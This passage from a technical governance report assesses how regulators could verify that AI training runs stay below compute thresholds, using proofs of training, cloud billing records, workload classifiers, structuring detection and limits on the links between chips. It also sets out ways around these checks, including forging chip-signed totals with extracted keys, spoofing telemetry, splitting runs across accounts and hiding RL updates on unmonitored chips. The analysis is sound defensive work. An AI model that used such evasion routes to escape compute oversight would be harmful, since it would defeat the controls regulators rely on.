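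Checking every step would close the gap, but it would take far more compute than the training run itself. By the team's formulas, a full proof of one step takes about 27 chip-days for a model with 3 billion weights (28 layers, each 3,072 numbers wide), so proving all 110,000 steps would take about 8,000 chip-years. Replaying that model's entire run of 10^21 FLOP takes 23 chip-days at 50% utilisation. For short runs, replay on a trusted cluster therefore takes far less compute, and zero-knowledge proofs make sense only for owners who can't let their data into such a cluster.

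### Systems that prove fine-tuning

Researchers have made more practical progress with fine-tuning, because an adapter has few weights to update. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update of LoRA fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) goes further by combining the proofs of all steps into one certificate, which shows that a model came from a public starting model through a declared procedure. It reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof. The preprint's results would need independent replication before a regulator relied on them.

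Two older systems, zkDL and Kaizen, prove ordinary training of image networks. The table below compares the largest models reported for each type of proof.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Training of an image network | Tens of millions of weights | – |
| Kaizen | Training of an image network | VGG-11, an 11-layer network | About 15 minutes per step |
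| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Performance of a finished model | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

At 250 seconds per step, a fine-tuning job of 1,200 steps would take three and a half days to prove. A small laboratory could tolerate that delay for an occasional job.

Peigné and colleagues point out that earlier systems, including VeriLoRA, replace the chip's floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic that is easier to prove. The proof then covers slightly different weights from those the chip produced, so their hash would not match the hash of a snapshot taken during ordinary training. The laboratory would have to train with the whole-number arithmetic from the start.

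The newest system in the table, published by Liang and colleagues in October 2026, gives no compute total. The owner commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test data, and the owner proves how well the model does on it. The work needed for the proof does not depend on the length of training, because the proof does not cover training. It could support a claim about what a model can do, but not about how much compute was used to train it.

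### Weights that arrive without a total

For years, most weights would have no total, because no chip now in use produces one. A verifier can't treat a missing total as zero, or anyone could erase a model's history by copying the file. The safe rule is to treat the total as unknown and refuse the exemption unless the model appears in a register of starting models.

The basic scheme from Peigné and colleagues has the same problem at the start of a run. The owner commits to the starting weights but doesn't have to prove that they are random, so a total that begins at zero could belong to a model that already had months of training. Peigné and colleagues describe a possible extension that would prove where the starting weights came from. This proof would need a public standard for generating random weights, which Shavit's rule about known seeds could supply.

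Chips outside the system would also keep producing weights with no compute total attached. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They say that hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips have no known owner, and that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

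### Whether fine-tuning inherits the original total

A fine-tuned model's total has to include the compute used to train the model it came from. Otherwise, a laboratory could hide a large run by splitting it into a chain of smaller jobs. A laboratory that adapts a large model could therefore never prove short use by the total alone, so the verifier also needs to know how much compute the laboratory added.

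| Job | Total at the start | Added by the job | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model on 8 chips for 30 days | 0 | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Fine-tuning of a published model on 8 chips for a week | 10^25 | 5 × 10^21 | Just over 10^25 |
| Fourth monthly job in a chain on 1,000 chips | 7.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |

In the third row, the same operator did all the earlier work. To distinguish this case from ordinary fine-tuning, the verifier has to know whose chips produced the starting total. The flexHEG log could help, because it lists the compute by session. If the guarantee processors also signed a list of their own past sessions, the laboratory could show that none of its chips appeared in the original run. The log would have to remain available for as long as people used the model, and the original developer might not want to publish how many chips it had used.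 A proof that gives only F(t) doesn't break the compute down by session, so each run would have to refer to the proof of the run before it.

### If somebody breaks the hardware

Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret keys. An owner could then use those keys to sign a false total for any weights, and a verifier could not tell the certificate from a real one. In the flexHEG design, one compromised device could also imitate the chips it had exchanged data with, although having each chip occasionally sign with its private key would limit this. The same attack would undermine weight snapshots, because their hashes also rely on the chip's security features.

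Tee and Happel suggest identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead of its keys. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It could detect a certificate from the wrong chip, but not an incorrect count from the right one.

Zero-knowledge proofs depend less on the chip, since a stolen key doesn't make false arithmetic pass. But in Peigné's scheme, the owner's hashes still need an outside record. A network card with signed software has the same weakness as other devices that rely on hidden keys, while a tap the verifier owns does not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture all of a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust, but the design is still schematic.

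All of these physical attacks require possession of the chip. A laboratory that rents chips from a cloud company never has them in its building, and the company keeps its own records of what it rented out.

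## Usage records kept by cloud providers

Cloud companies bill by the chip and the hour, so they already record how many chips a customer used and for how long, which an inspector can't determine from a weight shard. If an inspector found a shard on a rented chip, the provider could look up who was renting the chip at that moment and how many others they had. The university group could offer its bill as evidence if it rented its eight chips.

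### What providers record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how regulators could use cloud providers' usage records. It draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with commercial providers, and considers how easily a customer could falsify each type of record.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
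| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Machines requested, hours used | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | In part, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server | Chip utilisation, memory traffic | Some providers do | In part, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
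| Contents of the job | Code, data, settings | No | – |

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Heavy traffic to another site could mean that chips there took part in the same job.

Cloud providers don't normally see a customer's code or data, and Heim and colleagues don't want them to. A bill is therefore much less intrusive than a training transcript, and the customer has nothing to prepare or store.

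### From a bill to a compute total

A cloud provider knows a customer's chip-hours from the bill, so it can estimate the customer's compute by the European Commission's first method, assuming only the utilisation rate. If the provider has measurements, such as operation counts or memory traffic, it can use them instead.

The following figures are for two 30-day jobs on H100s, at the peak speed in the Commission's example.

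| | 8 chips | 4,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours on the bill | 5,760 | 2,880,000 |
| Compute at 50% utilisation | 1.0 × 10^22 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Compute at 100% utilisation | 2.1 × 10^22 | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP at 50% | 80 years | 59 days |

The utilisation rate makes no practical difference to the small job. Even at peak speed for the whole month, the eight chips would do only 0.2% of the work needed to reach 10^25 FLOP. For the large job, the assumed rate determines whether the total exceeds the European threshold, so the provider would need measurements. Such estimates can also vary with the assumed peak speed. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the peak speed used here and the same utilisation, about 38,000 would be enough.

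The billed total covers everything the customer did on the rented chips, so no single job on them can have used more. If the total is far below the threshold H, the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips were doing. The bill also helps a laboratory that fine-tunes a downloaded model, because it shows the most compute the laboratory itself could have added.

The bill can't show whether the customer combined the billed chips in one run with chips under another account, at another provider or in its own building.

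### Telling training from inference

When a customer's total is near or above H, the provider has to find out how much of it went into training, which researchers call workload classification. This classification could also help with the time that replay leaves unexplained, because an owner with no training run to declare could show that the chips were idle or only running inference.

Early studies identified programs on scientific computers. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) describes how to recognise programs running on a rack of machines from one power sensor. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from a university cluster. Their classifiers used 60 seconds of readings from each chip, such as utilisation, temperature and power. All the labelled jobs were training runs, so the classifiers learned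 to distinguish types of neural network, not training from inference.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) studied whether a chip's built-in readings can reveal hidden training, a question that matters to regulators. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of Nvidia chip and recorded nine readings once a second. Training should be recognisable because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a model uses roughly three times as much energy per token in training as in inference.

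Power measurements from outside the chip give similar results. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes using a probe around the power cables of a single H200 to record its power draw while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. The optimiser's update was the clearest sign of training. It mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

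Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on the owner's declared work, in this case inference and idling. The detector raised an alarm at anything else.

| Study | Recordings | What the classifier distinguished | Result | Unfamiliar work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 jobs | 26 designs of neural network | 93% correct with the best random forest | Same 26 designs in the test |
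| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs | Training and everything else | 98.2% correct | 97.6% on new workloads; over 99% on new chip types |
| *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | 930 recordings of five seconds | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% correct | The 97% is for models the classifier had not seen |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours | Declared work and everything else | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | No training examples used |

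These results are for undisguised work, except for Kimpson's, which include disguised training, and Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2%, which covers their whole collection. In the two studies that trained classifiers on examples of training, detection stayed high against most attempts at disguise but fell sharply against a few that the classifier had not been trained on. Kimpson's method avoids this problem but needs trustworthy recordings of the declared work. If the owner could tamper with those recordings, the detector might miss training without any sign of a problem.

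False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of jobs that were not training. A provider with 100,000 such jobs a year would have to investigate about 3,000 of them. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, eight chips would produce about 650 false alarms a month, though one alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if every mistake led to a report to a regulator. They also noted that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, so the results might not hold in a commercial data centre.

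Reinforcement learning already mixes training and inference. Ansari warns that the distinction between them may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as developers use more compute at inference and adapt models in more powerful ways.

### Telling small training runs from large ones

Even a classifier that recognises training perfectly would give the same result for the university's server and for each of the 500 servers in a 4,000-chip run. The largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments had eight chips, and the two power studies used one chip. Their classifiers do not estimate how many chips a job is using.

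Network records are more helpful here. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe a system that has run on a large commercial training platform since October 2024. Its purpose is to find the causes of slow training. The provider knows which machines each customer has rented but not how the customer has divided them into jobs, so the system first has to work out which chips belong together:

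1. The network switches record the source, destination and size of every data flow for about a minute.
2. Whenever two chips exchange data, the system puts them in the same group. If A communicates with B and B with C, all three end up together.
3. The switches can't see traffic inside a server, so one job may first appear as several groups. The system merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.

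Jiang and colleagues report that this method identified training jobs with 100% accuracy, and they demonstrate it on clusters with 2,880 chips. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the size of a job from a provider's records, but the customers had no reason to hide anything. Like a network tap, the method misses an eight-chip job that runs inside one server, although the absence of traffic to other servers would be useful evidence.

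Most jobs use so few chips that a provider can immediately rule them out as large training runs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two clusters with 4,704 chips in total, where the average job requested 6.3 chips. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) covers 3,079 jobs that each used at least 128 chips on one company's training cluster. Only 18.3% used 512 or more, and 3.6% (about 110 jobs) used 5,000 or more.

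The provider has to track both how many chips a customer uses and how long the customer keeps them, including across separate jobs, because 512 H100s at 50% utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 15 months.

### Detecting jobs split across accounts and providers

Banks have to watch for customers who break up a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider the same problem for compute. They cover three categories: jobs that follow one another, jobs that run in parallel and exchange data, and training disguised as other work. Their proposal depends on five assumptions:

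1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced of its time.
2. Providers can record each job's chips, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, possibly under a customer number instead of a name.
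5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

The first step is to sort individual jobs. Let C_W be a job's total compute, t_W its duration and B_W the speed of the links between its servers. The provider compares C_W with a threshold C, compute per second (C_W/t_W) with a threshold R, and B_W with a threshold B.

- The job is "training" if the customer declares it as such, or if C_W ≥ C, C_W/t_W ≥ R and B_W ≥ B.
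- It is "potentially training" if at least one of the three conditions holds.
- Otherwise it is "non-training".

Despite the labels, this method mostly sorts jobs by size. A large weather simulation could count as training, while a small, undeclared training run would count as non-training. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they consider a missed run much worse. They also argue that customers can't evade the thresholds by disguising a job, since they can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. This makes the size test harder to evade than the classifiers above, which depend on the pattern of activity.

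For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest setting C at 10^24 in this step, so that the parts of a split run are still visible. They give no number for R but say that it should be low enough that a developer who stays below it needs at least three or four years to train a frontier model. For three years, this gives:

R = 10^26 / (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second

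This is the output of about 2,100 H100s at 50% utilisation. The 4,000-chip job exceeds both C and R and, with the usual fast links, would count as training. The eight-chip job is far below both, and it runs on one server, so it has no links between servers to measure.

In the second step, the central body or provider takes all of one customer's possible training jobs and looks at every interval of time between the first and the last. It adds up the compute of jobs that follow one another, which gives C_s, and flags the customer for inspection if:

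C_s ≥ C or C_s/t_comb ≥ R

Here t_comb is the combined duration of the jobs, and C is now the full legal threshold. The same test applies to parallel jobs that exchange more than an amount of data D, and then to combinations of both kinds. Seferis and Fist would set D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by its number of training updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For a model of 2 terabytes and 100,000 updates, a thousandth of the product is 200 terabytes.

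This procedure works well against chained jobs. Splitting a run into monthly jobs doesn't change how much compute the customer uses per second, so a customer who exceeds R is flagged during the first job. If the reports cover all providers, switching providers between jobs doesn't prevent this either.

### How far the assumptions hold

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. Their conclusion seems reasonable for runs well above 10^26 operations, but weaker at the European threshold of 10^25.

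Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would need more than ten providers to split a run successfully, but they assume a threshold slightly above the compute of current models, which is no longer true of the European threshold. To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 18 months at 50% utilisation, a developer needs about 4,300 H100s. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 430, or 54 servers. Far more than ten companies could probably supply that many, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner, which suggests that some of these suppliers would be outside any reporting system.

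The rate limit can also flag small users. For a threshold of 10^25, R corresponds to about 210 H100s. Suppose a laboratory rents 240 chips for one day. It does the same amount of work as the university group does with eight chips in 30 days, but it would be flagged because its rate is above R. Short, intensive jobs are common in research, and this one uses about 0.1% of the compute the rule is meant to catch. A regulator could exempt customers whose total over the past three years was far below H, but the formula as written does not.

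Algorithmic progress would make the limit stricter over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If regulators lowered a threshold of 10^26 to match, R would fall from about 2,100 chips to about 80 in three years. The university group would still be below the limit, but many other small users would not.

Heim and colleagues' comparison shows that the records are weakest at establishing who the customer is. The procedure starts from one customer, so it combines jobs from two accounts only if someone has established that both belong to the same party. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the stricter checks that banks make on risky clients, including checks on who ultimately owns a company. Such checks may be practical for the few customers who rent thousands of chips, but much less so for everyone who rents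 a few dozen.

The obstacles to shared reporting are mostly political. Heim and colleagues built on US Executive Order 14110, which would have required American providers to report foreign customers' largest training runs. The US government rescinded the order in January 2025. Even with new rules, providers in different countries would have to report to a body they all accepted, and customers could move to countries that did not take part.

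Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail for parallel jobs that train almost independently and exchange very little data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists detecting decentralised training and reliably classifying workloads as unsolved questions.

The paper supports its claims by argument, without experiments. It gives no values for R, B or D, no false-alarm rate and no results from a provider's real records. As written, the second step also requires checking every subset of a customer's jobs, and 30 jobs have about a billion subsets. A provider would need a faster method, such as checking the customer's overall total first. A trial on a year of anonymous billing records from two or three providers, with some artificial split runs added, would answer many of these questions at little cost.

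### When the prover owns the data centre

All of this depends on the provider being independent of the customer. Many leading developers run their own data centres or have close financial ties to the company that does. Heim and colleagues warn that the developer and provider then both benefit from fast progress and have unusually strong incentives to agree on false reports. In a dispute between states, a provider in the prover's own country would hardly count as independent either.

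An owner who keeps the records can change them, because readings from the chip reach the verifier through software that the owner controls. The owner could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold for owners who might do this only with additional hardware protection. The chip would have to provide readings that the owner can't alter, sign them on their way to the verifier, and check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Meeting those requirements would again mean securing a chip in its owner's building.

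A verifier with its own probe doesn't have to trust the chip, but somebody has to install the probe and probably watch over it continuously. The probe also measures the type of work, not the size of the run. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks, whistleblower protection and a register of chip sales. The register would at least give the verifier a count of chips that doesn't come from the owner.

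The university group that owns its server has no provider's bill to show. It could rent chips instead, which might be the easiest way for a small user to get a credible record. If it keeps its server, a sales register could confirm that it bought only eight chips, but the verifier would still need to know whether those chips had been used with others elsewhere.

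## Experiments with limits on the links between chips

If a verifier can't find out afterwards which chips worked together, it could limit in advance which chips can do so. The owner would keep its chips in pods, small groups with fast links inside and only slow links to everything outside. A small run fits inside one pod, but a large run needs chips from many pods, which would have to exchange gradients over the slow links at every step. A chip shown to have stayed in such a pod all month can't have contributed much to an ordinary large run, whatever weights the verifier finds in its memory.

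In a 2023 footnote, Shavit suggested restricting the connections of exempt chips. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips that are tightly networked with one another but hard to connect to other chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, credit Kulp and colleagues with introducing the mechanism. It has since entered the debate on export controls. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists fixed sets and slow links among the ways to prevent exported chips from being used for unauthorised training.

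Scher and Thiergart made a theoretical case for such limits in 2024, and several groups turned it into designs and prototypes in 2026. Most of these are meant to show that a data centre runs only inference. Proof of short use is a more modest goal, because it allows small training runs.

### Traffic in training and in inference

In data parallelism, every pod has to send its gradient and receive the combined one at each step. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, this update is about 1 terabyte. At 10 megabytes per second, it takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If U is the size of the update, B the speed limit and t the time the chips calculate between exchanges, then:

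slowdown ≈ 1 + U/(B · t)

If t is 10 seconds, training would take about 10,000 times as long. The formula assumes that the chips wait while the update is in transit.

Inference needs far less communication than training, because separate copies of a model don't have to exchange anything. Sarbakysh and Moskvin compare the two for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight and 10 seconds per training step, each copy of the model must exchange more than 250 gigabytes per second with the others. A pod of 72 chips that only answers requests processes at most about 10,000 tokens per second per chip, so at two bytes per token it needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, nearly 200,000 times less.

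A small run inside a pod needs even less. In the university group's three-day run from the replay example, the gradients stay inside the server and only the 220 gigabytes of text have to come in from outside. The text could arrive during the run at slightly less than 1 megabyte per second. The 6 gigabytes of finished weights could leave in 100 minutes at the same speed.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider it a drawback that link limits don't stop small training runs inside a group of chips. That would be a drawback under a treaty that banned new training, but an exemption for small users depends on those runs remaining possible.

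The limit is more of a nuisance for large files. At 1 megabyte per second, a laboratory would need 23 days to download an open model of 2 terabytes. The limit could instead apply to the average speed over a longer period, or the rules could permit rare bursts. The laboratory could also load the model through a server the verifier trusts, which would first check that the weights are on an approved list. The register of starting models could supply that list.

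### What the prototypes measured

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea under the supervision of Aaron Scher, from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They used two rented servers, linked by 100-gigabit Ethernet, with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Software on each server reported the traffic every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages.

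| Work | Model | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 2–3 GB per second |
| Ordinary training | Mixtral, 3.7 billion weights | 2–3 GB per second |
| Training with rare exchanges | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Long silences, then bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB per second |
| Text inference | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | About 0.00001 GB per second |
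| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Up to 0.0007 GB per second |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Below 0.001 GB per second |

An alarm set at 1 megabyte per second separated all the training runs from all the inference, except when an inference server first loaded its model. Another alarm was set for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, and such totals were more reliable in the experiments than momentary speeds.

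They conclude that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. They don't report a measured slowdown, but their totals allow a rough estimate. The ordinary run transferred more than 10 terabytes at about 2 gigabytes per second, so it lasted around an hour and a half. At 1 megabyte per second, the same transfer would take 116 days, or about 2,000 times as long. The run with rare exchanges transferred about 100 gigabytes, which would take 28 hours. If its calculations took as long as those of the ordinary run, the limit would slow it by a factor of only about 20. So an alarm works well against both runs, but a speed limit works much better against the ordinary one.

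The experiment was small, and the links inside each server were about 20 times slower than in a typical production machine. The monitoring also ran as software on the owner's computers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable".

Amodo Design, a hardware firm, has built a prototype that limits the links between chips using data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. It works on single trays, the server modules that slide into a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite its success as support for the method but give no figures for the limit or the slowdown. *Fides*, an open-source test bed for verification methods, cites a status report in which Amodo graded its work on new network taps and bandwidth limits as "not started". That grade may refer to a more finished device than the prototype. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* benchmarks ways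 of fingerprinting traffic on DPUs and ordinary processors, but this is for recording traffic rather than limiting it.

### Designs for whole data centres

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* contains the most detailed design. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. In this design, each pod is one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which is enough to serve a model with 6 trillion weights. A device on the rack's outgoing connection limits traffic to 125 megabytes per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. Requests reach the pods only through a router that picks a pod at random, so one pod can't easily send data to a specific other pod.

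Lucid set the limit by estimating how much traffic the busiest legitimate pod would need. A rack can read at most about 450,000 tokens per second, which comes to 5 or 6 megabytes per second with a generous allowance for packaging. Requests full of images could require 30 to 60 megabytes per second, and the limit is about twice that.

The design is meant to prevent the training of models about ten times larger than those the pods serve. A model with 60 trillion weights would have to be spread over at least 16 pods, each holding some of its layers. Every token's intermediate results would then cross the slow links on the way forward and again on the way back. Lucid estimates the slowdown I as:

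I ≥ τ · 2(S − 1) · b / (f · B)

- τ is the number of tokens a pod could train on per second without the limit, about 12,000.
- S is the number of pods that hold one copy of the model.
- b is the size of the intermediate results for one token, about 32 kilobytes.
- f is the share of pods to which a given message is useful, about 1/S.
- B is the speed limit, 125 megabytes per second.

With 16 pods, the result is about 1,500. If the owner could compress the intermediate results to a quarter of their size, it would be about 370. Lucid gives 350 as a cautious minimum. At about 370, training a model with 10^27 FLOP would take 26 billion chip-hours instead of 69 million. Even 10,000 such racks would need about four years.

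These figures come from an appendix that an AI research tool generated. The formula is simple enough to check, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The result falls to between 25 and 220 if the owner decides which pods share a router, so Lucid recommends that an auditor assign pods to routers at random and reassign them regularly.

The estimate also doesn't apply to a model that fits inside one pod. At the 8 bytes per weight that Lucid assumes for training, a rack's 13.5 terabytes of fast memory can hold a model with about 1.7 trillion weights. Several pods could each train a complete copy of such a model and exchange only updates. Such models can still exceed a compute threshold if they train for long enough, so the design is better suited to limiting the size of new models than to enforcing a limit in FLOP.

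Lucid's design wouldn't suit the university group either, because it would restrict each pod to inference. Lucid acknowledges that this would badly disrupt fine-tuning, interactive debugging and research with custom software. A small laboratory could use the limit on link speed without the rest of the design.

The idea also appears in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course and calls it Plan A. The plan includes physically removing the fast network between racks, leaving only the network for prompts and answers. That network is still fast enough for a lot of training, so it would need a speed limit as well.

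The AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate is that governments could keep the unmonitored share of the world's compute down to 0.1%. This suggests slowing training on monitored chips by a factor of about 1,000. At that point, all the monitored chips together could do about as much training as the hidden ones, so slowing them further would achieve little. If 5% of compute were hidden, a slowdown by a factor of about 20 would reach the same point.

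*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes a much lower limit of 100 kilobytes per second for each rack. It starts from Google's reported 480 trillion tokens a month and computing capacity equivalent to about 3 million H100s. At that rate, a rack equivalent to 100 H100s would handle about 6,000 tokens, or about 20 kilobytes, per second. The two limits differ mostly because this figure is an average for text, while Lucid planned for a rack processing images at full capacity.

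| Source of the limit | Limit | Applies to | Time to send a 1-terabyte update |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | 0.1 MB per second | One rack | 116 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB per second | Link between two servers | 11.6 days |
| Example used above | 10 MB per second | One pod | 28 hours |
| Lucid | 125 MB per second | One rack | 2.2 hours |
| Fast network between racks, without a limit | 400,000 MB per second | One rack | 2.5 seconds |

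### Training that communicates rarely

These slowdowns apply only if training continues to need frequent, large exchanges. Researchers have worked for years on methods that let groups of chips train separately for longer and then exchange smaller updates, mainly so that developers can combine distant data centres. These methods raise t and lower U in the first formula, which shrinks the slowdown. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* cites work by Google in which chips exchanged updates about 2,000 times less often with little loss in performance.

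The largest published runs of this kind are still well below the size of leading models. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, kept its chips at 36% to 41% of their peak speed. Meta's Llama 3.1 run with 405 billion weights, in a conventional data centre, achieved 38% to 43%. By this measure INTELLECT-1 was only a few per cent slower, though the measure doesn't show whether the model learned as much from each operation. Covenant-72B is about seven times the size of INTELLECT-1 and used 20 separate copies of the model. Its slowdown is unknown because its developers published no comparison with the same model trained conventionally. If its communication figures carried over to a trillion weights and a limit of 10 megabytes per second, training would take roughly ten times as long as normal, far short of a factor of 1,000.

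Reinforcement learning is a different problem, because most of the work is inference, with a model attempting tasks. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* says these attempts are easier to spread over many sites than the main phase of training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a developer could run the attempts on monitored chips and calculate the weight updates on hidden ones. Speed limits alone might then hardly slow the training.

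A pod could therefore help a large run without training anything, which is a weakness in proof of short use. Eight chips generating 10,000 tokens per second each would produce 160 kilobytes of text per second, well within a limit of 1 megabyte per second. But a pod of this size has so little compute that the weakness matters only when there are thousands of exempt pods.

Supporters of link limits can reply that rare exchanges were still easy to distinguish from inference in the MIRI experiment, and that a limit on volume would allow few of them. A limit of 2 gigabytes an hour comes to 1.4 terabytes a month, which is not much more than one update of a trillion weights.

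Lucid adds that most methods with rare exchanges require each pod to hold a complete copy of the model and the optimiser's state, which is difficult for small pods. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for about 53 billion weights at 12 bytes each. Training a model of this size with 10^25 FLOP would take 31 trillion tokens. That is a lot but not impossible, since Epoch AI reports that Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on more than 30 trillion. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 310 trillion. The memory limit is therefore much more convincing at the American thresholds than at the European one.

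Most replies to the objection about reinforcement learning add checks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* recommends frequent memory wipes, precise recomputation of outputs, or proof that the declared work uses more than 95% of the chips' capacity. It estimates that any one of these would hold back training by at least a year with today's methods, unless AI speeds up the search for better ones. A regulator would have to review its limits regularly in any case, because a slowdown measured in 2026 could be out of date a year later.

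### How large a run each pod permits

A pod's chips can train freely with one another, so the pod's computing power determines the largest run it can complete alone. The figures below assume H100s at 50% utilisation and Lucid's estimate of 2.88 × 10^17 FLOP per second for a rack of GB200s using 8-bit arithmetic.

| Pod | FLOP in 30 days | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
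| 8 H100s | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 80 years |
| 64 H100s | 8.2 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 10 years |
| 512 H100s | 6.6 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 72 GB200s | 7.5 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^24 | 13 months |

One rack of GB200s could therefore pass the European threshold in little more than a year without sending any gradients outside the rack, but it would need about 11 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A rack may be a sensible pod for an agreement about the largest models, but it is too big for an exemption under European law.

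The rules should also define a pod by its computing speed instead of its number of chips. At the European threshold, Seferis and Fist's three-year rate limit would allow about 210 H100s but only about 26 GB200s.

Chaining jobs doesn't change the times in the table. An operator could move a partly trained model from one pod to the next, since this needs only one transfer per job. But only one pod would train the model at a time, so a chain of eight-chip pods would still take 80 years.

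Pods that work in parallel are the greater risk. If M eight-chip pods train together and the limit slows them by a factor of I, they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 80 × I/M years. With 1,000 such pods, that takes 80 years at a slowdown of 1,000, eight years at a slowdown of 100, and less than ten months at a slowdown of 10. Coordinating more pods would probably make training less efficient, so the actual times would be somewhat longer. Even so, a regulator setting the speed limit must also consider how many pods it will exempt and whether their owners could cooperate.

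### Checking that the wiring stayed as declared

None of this helps if the owner connects a second cable. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would require the owner to attest, preferably with secure hardware, that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered its readings. Their prototype watched only the main network connection and the links inside each server. A complete version would have to cover every other network port, including those technicians use to manage the machines.

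Lucid relies more on physical checks. Inspectors would open the machines at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. Cameras, purpose-built enclosures and random visits would then protect the equipment. If the two sides don't trust each other's limiters, each could install its own in series on the same cable. The slower limiter would set the speed, so neither side could secretly raise it.

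*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers it impractical to limit the dense copper backplane that connects the chips within a rack, so a pod would have to include at least all the chips that backplane connects. It expects that governments could securely remove the fast cables between racks and install limiters with a year's notice.

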